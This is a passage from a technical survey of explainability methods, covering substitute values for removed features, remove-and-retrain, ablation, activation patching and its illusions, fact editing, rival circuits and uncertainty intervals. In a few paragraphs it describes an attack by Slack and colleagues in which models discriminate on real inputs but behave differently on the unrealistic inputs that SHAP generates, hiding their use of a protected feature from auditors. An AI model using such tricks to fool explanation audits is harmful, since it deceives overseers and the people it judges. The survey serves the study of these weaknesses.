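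The last row imitates a generative model that fills each gap with one plausible value. Analysts use generated values because they rarely have enough cases that match on all the other features. The explanation then also depends on the generator. The generator in this example never produces the lower income that one in five applicants with savings has, so income appears not to matter.

In images, a replacement that seems neutral can leave much of the information in place. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares ways of colouring over segments of a photograph. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less information from the classifier than filling every segment with the same colour. The difference grew as the segments became smaller, because a small segment is already nearly uniform in colour.

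### Inputs that never occur

In the table, the 15 points for savings come entirely from the combination of a $50,000 income and no savings, which no applicant has. Janzing and colleagues would accept this, because an intervention breaks the correlations between inputs. A clerk could type that combination into the form, and the bank's rule would score it.

A trained network is less predictable than a written rule. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with three inputs, the third of which is always the product of the other two. Drawing the third input independently almost always creates an impossible case, and the output then depends on how the network extrapolates beyond its training data. They argue that this reveals little about the network's output for a real case. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a classifier that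 tends to label any image with many random black pixels as a dog. If an analyst uses black pixels to mask parts of a photograph of a dog, this tendency will affect the explanation.

Conditional draws avoid impossible inputs but cause other problems, so Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. With d features, an exact calculation can require 2ᵈ distributions. The results also depend on which features the analyst lists. In the first Shapley example, the value function was 2 for feature 1, 6 for feature 2 and 10 for both, which gave Shapley values of 3 and 7. Suppose the form also contains an exact copy of feature 2. With conditional expectations, the copy is as informative as the original, and feature 1, feature 2 and the copy each get a Shapley value of 3.33. Feature 2 is now rated no more important than feature 1, although every prediction is the same.

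Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, nevertheless argue for replacing removed values only in ways that produce realistic inputs. Many formulas give the same outputs for every input that can occur but have different marginal Shapley values, so a dishonest developer could choose the formula with the most acceptable explanation. The researchers trained a network on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The original and retrained networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. The marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero after retraining, while the conditional values for the two networks were similar.

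The marginal value of zero may still have been correct, because the second network may have stopped using the entry for sex and relied on correlated entries instead, much as the moving company relied on lifting scores. A more serious problem for marginal values is an attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues, which Kumar and colleagues describe. Slack's team built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that SHAP generates. These models use the protected feature in real decisions, but the explanations suggest that they don't.

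Conditional values have the opposite weakness, because they can be the same for a model that uses an input and a model that can't use it. This happened with the two digit-recognition networks in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

In another test, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, the features were either all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the rest, the first five features were close to one of these numbers and the other 15 were close to the other. A model identified these outliers perfectly. They counted an explanation of its output as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest Shapley values. Explanations that used marginal draws were wrong a quarter of the time with little noise and two thirds of the time with the most noise, because mixing values from different points creates new outliers. Explanations that used conditional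 draws were wrong far less often.

This standard of correctness favours conditional values, though. The first five features explain why a point is unusual in the data. But a model that detects a mismatch between the first and seventh features uses both, so giving the seventh some credit isn't clearly a mistake.

### Unfamiliar inputs in practice

Masking can bias a classifier towards one class. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a vision transformer that correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the transformer classified it as healthy, although the tumour was still visible. They measure this missingness bias as the KL divergence between the distribution of classes a model predicts for masked inputs and the distribution it predicts for the originals. For example,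 if a model labels half of the original scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

One remedy corrects the model's outputs without changing the model. If z contains the model's scores for each class, the corrected scores are Wz + b. Training chooses W and b so that the corrected answer for a masked input matches the model's original answer for the full input. On brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for the corrected model preserved its prediction better on their own. However, training rewards the original answer even when the mask covers the tumour. The explanation also describes the model and the correction together, so it may not be accurate for the model alone.

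Some networks don't need a replacement value. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and can run without some of them. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows partly masked photographs that transformers classified correctly without the masked patches. ResNet-50, which needs a value for every pixel, misclassified them.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing words from text. They trained ten copies each of BERT and the similar model RoBERTa on each of two datasets, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. The five methods were:

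- hiding the word from the network's attention
- replacing it with a special mask symbol
- deleting it, which shortens the text
- setting the vector that represents it to zero
- averaging the predictions over replacement words from a language model.

The first two methods preserved accuracy best. On SST-2, one of the two datasets, RoBERTa's accuracy was up to 4.72 percentage points lower with deletion than with the best method, and BERT's was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors. Generated words were often more than 10 points worse, which is surprising because they should produce the most natural text. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is. If a generator turns "a great film" into "a dull film", the model ought to change its answer, which lowers accuracy even though the text is natural.

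Hase and colleagues give another argument against unfamiliar inputs. When someone replaces words in the input to a fixed model, the replacement certainly causes any change in the output, but the size of that change can depend on factors other than the training data. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Removing the word leaves only the mask symbol, which never appeared in training, so the output depends largely on the network's random starting weights and training settings. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

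Hase and colleagues' solution is to add randomly masked copies of the examples to the training data. This reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised it on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. The choice of substitute then made little difference. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they searched at random for the words whose removal would most reduce the model's confidence. Removing those words reduced confidence by 56 points in ordinary models and 32 in models trained with masked copies, so much of the effect in ordinary models was probably a reaction to unfamiliar inputs. However, this solution produces a different model, so it can't explain one already in use.

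### Retraining after removal

Researchers have also used retraining to test attribution methods. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They used each method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked ones with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. The more accuracy falls, the better the method scores.

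In their experiments, ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore happened because the images were unfamiliar, not because information was lost. Tests like Schwab and Karlen's, which mask pixels without retraining, can't separate these two causes. In the ROAR test, Integrated Gradients and two other basic methods were no better than a random ranking, while two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

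Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the attributions. This matters when features are correlated. In the original bank example, the model uses only whether applicants have paid their bills, which for 90% of applicants matches whether they have a job. If we remove the record of paid bills and train a new model to predict it, the new model can use the job instead and be right for those 90%. The only feature that the original model uses would then seem to matter little.

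ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label remains in the data for a new model to learn. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of a dataset's key features. An experiment by Frye and colleagues shows that conditional Shapley values measure something similar. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features to predict whether people had taken LSD, then calculated Shapley values from the models' accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single model trained on all ten features.

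A method can also improve its ROAR score without revealing more about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the attributions before running the test. Blurring adds no information about the model, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant designed to correct some of ROAR's faults.

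The shape of the removed area seems to be responsible. A retrained network was 71% accurate on bird photographs missing half their pixels at random, but only 28% accurate when the missing half was a single random rectangle. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a bird's missing head. Blurred attributions tend to remove solid areas, which gives them an advantage.

### Replacing values inside the network

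Researchers call the removal of an internal value ablation. Zero ablation sets the value to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average, and resample ablation copies it from a random other input. Suppose a unit h is 4 for half of the inputs and 6 for the rest. The table gives the average squared change in the output for two simple networks:

| Network's output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
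|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance of h from 5 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second network always outputs 1, whether h is 4 or 6. Zero and mean ablation still make h look important, because they set h to values it never takes. Resampling correctly gives 0 here, but for the first network its error is twice that of mean ablation, because half of the time it inserts the value that belongs to the other kind of input.

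Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the network needs, and spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information. To minimise spoofing, they use the constant that changes the output least on average, as in the table's last column. No other substitute that ignores the input can do better, because a random substitute is a mixture of constants, and a mixture's average error can't be lower than its best constant's.

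"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" tested the method on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. The paper attributes most of the loss measured by the other three methods to spoofing. A limitation of optimal ablation is that the best constant can fall outside the component's normal range. The method shows how well the network could perform without the component's information, which may differ from what the component does in ordinary use.

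The choice of replacement value matters less for some conclusions. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits from five language models on six tasks, using both zero and mean ablation. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of large components such as attention heads, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of individual neurons. However, accuracy changes only when the model's top answer does, so it can miss differences that show up in the loss.

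Even copying values from real runs, as activation patching does, can produce an unrealistic state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the normal values of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. If they are (1, 0) in one run and (0, 1) in another, copying the first unit's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The researchers found that distributed alignment search (DAS) and other common methods also produce unrealistic states. These are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, which can make a false hypothesis appear correct.

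The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched values that are far from a component's normal distribution, and marks them as suspicious if patching also has a substantial effect on the output. This warning is useful, but patching a component that matters would also have a substantial effect.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) changes the input instead of overwriting units. Its algorithm repeatedly makes the smallest change to the input that lowers the chosen units at equal rates, until they reach zero. The network therefore passes only through states that some input can produce.

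Bleher's method changes a unit's value by moving the input, so it measures something different from an intervention on the unit itself. Suppose an input x feeds two units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 2x), and neither affects the other. If x is 1, overwriting h₁ with 0 leaves h₂ at 2. Reducing h₁ to 0 by moving the input requires x to fall to 0, which also reduces h₂ to 0. The method can therefore link units that only share a cause. The inputs it passes through may also be unlike any real data.

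Bleher tested the method on small networks that classify points on a plane. In 26 of 32 comparisons, established methods for finding circuits kept all the connections that both approaches could represent. But untrained networks produced structures about as large as trained ones did, so finding a complex structure doesn't show that the network learned it. The algorithm can also get stuck where a ReLU switches on or off, even if another input would reduce the chosen units to zero.

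### Matching the substitute to the purpose

Sometimes the purpose determines the substitute. If a bank's software records an empty income box as zero, zero is the right value for predicting what happens when applicants leave the box empty. If a hospital is deciding whether to stop ordering a blood test, it will need a model that works without the test, so it should train one and measure the loss of accuracy.

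An auditor who wants to know which entries an existing model uses has reason to use marginal draws. They could then repeat the calculation without the draws that create impossible cases. If the ranking stays the same, the model's behaviour on those cases isn't responsible for it. In the example at the start of this section, the ranking would change, because the importance of savings would fall from 15 to 0. The 15 points are still correct if the model is a written rule, but for a trained network the auditor would need more evidence, such as a test on a similar network that is known to use savings.

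Conditional draws suit questions about how informative a feature is among real applicants, but they require an accurate generator. An analyst can check the generator by hiding known values in records it wasn't trained on and comparing its draws with the hidden values.

Someone who wants to delete components from a network can judge each kind of ablation by how well the smaller network performs. To find out what a unit normally does, a researcher could patch in its values from closely matched inputs, then look for natural inputs that already produce those values. If the output on those inputs differs as the patching predicted, the effect is less likely to come from an unrealistic internal state.

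## Whether interventions single out one explanation

An engineer who overwrites a unit in a network can measure exactly how the output changes, but several simplified accounts of the network may predict the same change. Suppose three hidden units copy the inputs x, y and z, and the output adds all three in one step. One researcher believes the network computes x + y first, and another believes it computes y + z first. They test both ideas with the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (7, 2, 7).

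The first researcher sets the sum of the first two units to its source value, 9, leaving the third unit and the difference between the first two unchanged. The units become 4, 5 and 3, and the output is 12, the predicted 9 + 3. The second researcher does the same with the last two units, whose source sum is also 9. The units become 1, 4 and 5, and the output is 10, the predicted 1 + 9. Both accounts pass this test for every pair of inputs, although the network computes neither sum on the way to its output. As with the earlier addition network, swapping smaller parts helps, because replacing the first unit alone changes only x, which counts against the first account, and replacing the third alone changes only z, which counts against the second.

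### What a claim should specify

Joshi and colleagues argue that anyone who explains a network should state the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the class of interventions needed to measure it, and the equivalence class (the set of explanations that the evidence doesn't distinguish). They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. In the addition example, both researchers' accounts stay in the equivalence class until somebody swaps a single input.

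The estimand also determines which of Pearl's three levels a claim belongs to. In the earlier example of a language model that refuses some requests, observation shows only that a layer's values predict refusal, and intervention shows only that replacing those values changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts. A counterfactual concerns a single case. If a prompt tricked the model into a harmful answer, a counterfactual can show that a particular change to the layer would have made the model refuse.

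None of these results shows that the layer is the model's only means of refusing, or that the same change would work against a new trick. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in practice, but for a single stored prompt, an engineer can run the model again with the change. Showing that an explanation is unique is harder, because a researcher has to define a class of alternative explanations and show that they all fail.

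In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the paper's method supported. The team judged each claim partly by its verb, such as "encodes" or "mediates". Researchers may use these words loosely, so the study is better evidence of unclear language than of wrong results.

### Counting rival explanations

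In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit very small networks. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units that computed XOR, which is 1 if two binary inputs differ. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

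They first searched for circuits by deleting different combinations of units and connections and keeping every remaining sub-network that still gave all the right answers. This left 85 circuits. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' values. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

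They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that matched them under interchange interventions. The search found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

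These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because some rival circuits may differ only in which redundant units they include. For example, suppose h₁ is the sum of two binary inputs, and h₂ and h₃ are each 1 only when both inputs are 1. The network outputs "yes" if h₁ − 2h₂ − 2h₃ is more than 0.5. Deleting either h₂ or h₃ leaves every output correct, so the full network and the two smaller versions are all perfect circuits, but few people would consider them three different explanations of the network.

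A stricter test would compare the number the network calculates before it answers. For the input (1, 1), this is −2 in the full network and 0 without h₃, so only the full circuit passes. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. Redundant components also can't explain why two different algorithms matched the same network perfectly. To choose between the algorithms, a researcher would need an intervention for which they predict different outputs.

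### Alignment maps without restrictions

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers use an alignment map, which translates hidden values into new coordinates and back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task matches any network under five assumptions:

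- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden values, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of hidden values would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The first three assumptions suggest why this is possible. Since the hidden values identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's output after a swap, then select hidden values that make the network produce that output. The map performs the algorithm's calculation, whatever the network itself does. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. Their proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

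Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that a nonlinear map matching a network to an algorithm can often be learned. They reused the task that first tested DAS, in which a network decides whether two pairs of objects are related in the same way. The match with the expected algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones when the map was a rotation, but nearly perfect in all three when it was nonlinear. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the type of map. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. The exception was an algorithm that first copies one object, for which accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map. They suspect that their nonlinear map was too small for it.

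Another test used Pythia language models on indirect object identification, with an algorithm that first checks the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly in untrained models, which can't do the task. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of training, although the model only began to learn the task at about step 3,000. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

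That pattern suggests rotations reveal more about what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. But in some cases, rotations matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, so they may also supply part of the solution.

### The dispute over subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that even a patch along a single direction can be misleading. Its example is a network that copies its input x. The three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit does not affect the output. The second would affect it if it varied, but it is 0 for every input.

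Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in values from a run where it was 5. Patching h₃ changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues call the second result an illusion, because the direction combines h₁, which carries the information, with h₂, which affects the output, and the network never connects the two.

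They used DAS to find a similar direction in the feedforward block of one layer of GPT-2 small, for indirect object identification. Patching it reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole block made the right name slightly more likely. A direction in the residual stream, which adds up the outputs of successive layers, kept most of its effect in a similar test, with the reduction falling from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

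Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Only changes along the direction (0, 2, 1) affect the copying network's output. If we keep just the part of h₃ that lies along that direction, the output after the patch is 1.8 instead of 5.

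This objection depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues did not rescale it, though they say that Makelov and colleagues' program does. With rescaling, the patch gives 5 and h₃ passes, but the combination of h₁ and h₂ also gives 5. Without rescaling, the combination gives 2.6, which is better than h₃. Neither version of the test separates the genuine direction from the illusory one in this network.

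On GPT-2, the two teams obtained similar numbers but interpreted them differently. Patching the direction in the feedforward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues take as a failure to find any structure. They note that lowering the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would reduce the logit difference by about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so a large effect on the logit difference matters even if no single component changes the answer.

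Makelov and colleagues also disagree with Wu and colleagues about what makes an explanation correct. Makelov and colleagues concede that after a rotation of the copying network's hidden layer, the illusory direction takes the place of h₃, but they rely on the boundaries between a model's components to rule out such rotations. Wu and colleagues consider both descriptions of the network valid, just as x − x + x copies x in two ways.

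Both directions support the claim that a patch can control the output. To make a claim about how the network normally works, a researcher should check whether ordinary inputs change the part of the direction that affects the output. In the copying network, no input changes h₂. In GPT-2's feedforward block, the part that affects the output differed much less between the two name orders than the part with no effect.

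### Locating a fact and editing it

The same problem arises when researchers edit what a model recalls. A method called ROME can make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" by changing the weights of a single layer. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Makelov and colleagues recount.

To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, ROME replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For hidden values x, this adds (b·x)a to the layer's output. The product b·x is large when x represents the Eiffel Tower, and adding a makes the model more likely to answer "Rome". The edit can therefore work whether or not the layer previously supplied "Paris".

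Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these edits have nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, every success score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model becomes certain of the new answer. The interventions therefore relied on the same kind of unused route as the illusory patches.

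A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores a fact. A better test would be to disable the layer's contribution and check whether the model loses that fact but keeps others, although another component might compensate. Judging the quality of an edit requires different tests, such as whether the model still gives the new answer when the question is reworded and whether it also places the Eiffel Tower in Italy. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which edits failed when the wording changed.

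### Restricting the map and testing new cases

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe that a network stores the relevant features linearly. Requiring linearity prevents the map from performing an arbitrary calculation, but it doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In the addition example, both researchers used only rotations, which are linear maps. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network is a useful check, because an equally good match there would show that the match doesn't depend on what the network learned.

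Researchers can also test an explanation on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a nonlinear map on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification on prompts that challenged its supposed algorithm. They concluded that circuits may be more flexible and general than researchers had recognised. If a circuit still works where its supposed algorithm should fail, researchers may have found the right components but misdescribed what those components compute.

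If explanations agree on every input, testing new inputs can't separate them, so researchers also need interventions on which the explanations disagree. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this into a procedure. They start with a set of candidate models that fit the observations, and score each intervention by how much it changes. They then run an intervention on which two candidates disagree, discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result, and repeat. They certify that the remaining candidates agree when no intervention within a score limit separates them. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate correctly predicts its response to all interventions within that limit.

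Researchers tested this on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determined which of the other two to read, and the label was 1 if that digit was at least 5. High digits were reddish and low ones greenish, so a network could use either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 images made no mistakes on new images of this kind. But when the researchers edited one digit, the networks disagreed with the shape-based label 26% of the time, because they had learned to use colour.

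Khanzadeh and colleagues then examined 18 networks designed with one unit for each digit, which made the candidates easy to specify. Reaching a certificate took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. Whenever the true model was among the candidates, the certificate was correct to within 0.05 in the output probability.

The procedure can fail without warning if the true model isn't a candidate. Three of the networks bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. The candidates all predicted the same effect from overwriting this unit, so testing it would not have helped the procedure choose between them. With a higher cost limit, 97% of the runs that allowed such interventions ended with a false certificate. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these errors.

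If the surviving explanations are wrong about a share ρ of the allowed interventions, a researcher needs about ln(1/β)/ρ random checks to detect an error with probability 1 − β. For example, if they are wrong about 5% of the interventions, a 95% chance of detecting an error requires about 60 checks. In a large language model, the harder task would be to write down a set of candidate explanations that includes the true one.

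### Accepting several explanations

Sun and Toneva treat two explanations as equivalent if they fit exactly the same models. Their test, described earlier, looks for a shared explanation without having to identify it. To check the test against known answers, they devised six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two counted to find duplicates. Sun and Toneva built 100 networks for each algorithm.

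Networks that run the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test can detect a broad similarity as well as an exact match. But it compares networks by how well a linear transformation converts one's hidden values into the other's, so it depends on the assumption about linear features that Sutter and colleagues question. A useful further test would include networks that run the same algorithm but store its variables nonlinearly.

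Another response is to judge explanations by how useful they are. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks where success would mean progress towards a practical goal. Méloux and colleagues likewise accept that having several explanations may be harmless if each one helps people predict or control the network.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in use. In the coloured digits example, someone who thought the networks relied on shape would predict their answers perfectly until the colours changed.

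How finely an explanation must separate concepts also depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require separating only one group of related concepts from the rest, whereas editing knowledge requires separating each concept. An explanation that leaves "Paris" and "France" mixed together might be enough to steer a model away from talking about French cities, but not to change its answer about Paris alone.

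## How uncertain the estimated effects are

Overwriting a unit in a deterministic network with the same value, on the same input, always changes the output by the same amount. Uncertainty arises when an engineer wants the average effect over untested inputs, or estimates an effect instead of calculating it. Many methods express this uncertainty as an interval. A method's 90% intervals are calibrated if they contain the true value 90% of the time.

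### What an interval can include

In the earlier example, the applicant's savings earned 30 points from the bank. Their importance was 15 when the substitutes were drawn at random from all applicants, because half of the draws removed the points. An analyst who estimated this importance from 100 draws would get a 95% interval of about 12 to 18. With 10,000 draws, the interval would be about 14.7 to 15.3. But the importance is 30 if the substitute is zero, and 0 if the draws come only from applicants with the same income. More draws can't show which substitute is appropriate, because the interval describes only the uncertainty in estimating the quantity the analyst chose.

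An interval calculated from one causal diagram doesn't account for the possibility that another diagram is correct. To include that uncertainty, the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each plausible diagram and report the range of results, or give each diagram a probability.

Errors from limited data and computing time are easier to include. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) identifies three such errors for Shapley values, from fitting a model to finite data, sampling substitute values and sampling sets of features. A trained explanation model adds its own error. Part of this error depends on which examples the model was trained on, and retraining on others can reveal it. The rest, such as the error from using too simple a network, affects every retrained model in the same way.

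### CXPlain's ensembles

Schwab and Karlen estimate the uncertainty of CXPlain's importance shares with the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique:

1. Draw N examples from the N training examples at random, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Train an explanation model on this sample.
3. Repeat both steps M times.
4. For each feature, report the median of the M estimates, with their 5% and 95% quantiles as the ends of a 90% interval.

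Schwab and Karlen tested the intervals on the classifier that distinguishes handwritten eights from threes. For 100 test images, they ranked the pixels by how much masking each one lowered the classifier's log odds. A pixel's rank error is the difference between this rank and the one the explanation models gave it. They then measured the correlation between rank error and interval width for the top 2.5% of pixels, or about 20 per image. With five explanation models, the correlation was significantly higher than for random widths, and with 100 it was significantly higher than with five.

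They reasoned that calibrated intervals should produce a high correlation between width and error, but a high correlation doesn't show that intervals are calibrated. Suppose three estimates are wrong by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, and their intervals extend 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 to either side. Width and error correlate perfectly, yet no interval contains the true value. If all the intervals had the same width, that width couldn't correlate with error, but the intervals could still contain the true value 90% of the time.

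A NeurIPS reviewer asked Schwab and Karlen why they hadn't calculated the true importance of the features in the test images and checked CXPlain's intervals against it. They wrote in the published paper that the true importance is usually unavailable. But CXPlain's formula gives it for labelled images, so they could have counted how many of the true values fell inside the intervals.

Too few of the 90% intervals would probably have contained the true share. With five explanation models, an interval can't extend beyond the lowest and highest of the five estimates. Even if the true share behaved like a sixth estimate from the same distribution, it would be the lowest or highest of the six a third of the time, so the interval would contain it at most two thirds of the time.

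A larger ensemble avoids this problem but can still be overconfident. In the earlier example, identical applicants had a share of either 0.9 or 0.5 for the first feature, and the best single estimate was 0.7. With enough training data, every member of the ensemble would output about 0.7, and the interval would shrink around that value even though it is wrong for every applicant.

### Conformal intervals

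In *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023) instead base the intervals on the explanation model's measured errors. They set aside some cases, calculate the original method's attributions for them, and record how far the explanation model's estimates are from those attributions. With 99 such cases, a 90% interval extends from the estimate by the 90th smallest error in each direction. If that error is 0.06 and the estimate for a new case is 0.30, the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.36.

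This procedure, called conformal prediction, guarantees that at least 90% of the intervals contain the original method's attribution, if the new cases come from the same distribution as the ones set aside. In the example with shares of 0.9 and 0.5, an estimate of 0.7 would be wrong by 0.2 every time, so the interval would extend 0.2 to either side and contain both possible shares, however much data went into training.

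The guarantee holds on average across cases, so the intervals may fail more often for unusual applicants. It also applies to each feature separately, not to a whole explanation. Alkhatib and colleagues reduce the first problem by widening the intervals for cases that seem difficult, for instance because the original model's prediction is uncertain. They tested the method on 30 datasets, with an explanation model that imitated TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees. The simplest versions of the method were significantly faster than TreeSHAP, but those that estimated difficulty by searching for similar cases were significantly slower.

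*Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction* (Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson, 2024) applies conformal prediction to approximations such as FastSHAP. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) uses uncertainty to decide where to use more computation. Its method detects cases in which an explanation model probably produced a poor explanation, then improves those explanations, using the model's output as an initial guess. The user chooses what fraction of cases to treat this way.

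### Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a linear model to a network's outputs for altered copies of an input, and different random copies give different attributions. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, measure this variation without repeating the whole procedure. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, treat each output as

y = φ₁z₁ + … + φₚzₚ + ε

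where zᵢ records whether feature i is present in the copy, φᵢ is its importance and ε is the error of the linear model. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution for each φᵢ instead of a single number.

Slack and colleagues ran the kind of direct test that the CXPlain reviewer wanted. They calculated 95% intervals from 100 altered copies of an input, then checked whether the intervals contained the importance estimated from 10,000 copies. On two datasets about people, four kinds of photograph and seven handwritten digits, BayesLIME's intervals contained that estimate between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, and BayesSHAP's between 87.9% and 98.4%.

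The intervals are therefore well calibrated for one source of uncertainty, the limited number of copies. They don't account for the possibility that a linear model describes the network poorly. For the XOR function, the best linear model gives both inputs a weight of 0 and always predicts 1/2. With more copies, the intervals shrink around 0, although changing either input always changes the output. Slack and colleagues report the size of ε separately, which would reveal the problem here because every prediction is wrong by 1/2.

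The intervals also depend on how the copies replace missing features. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP are probably vulnerable to the earlier attack, in which a discriminatory model behaves differently on unrealistic inputs. Such an attack could produce a narrow interval around a misleading value.

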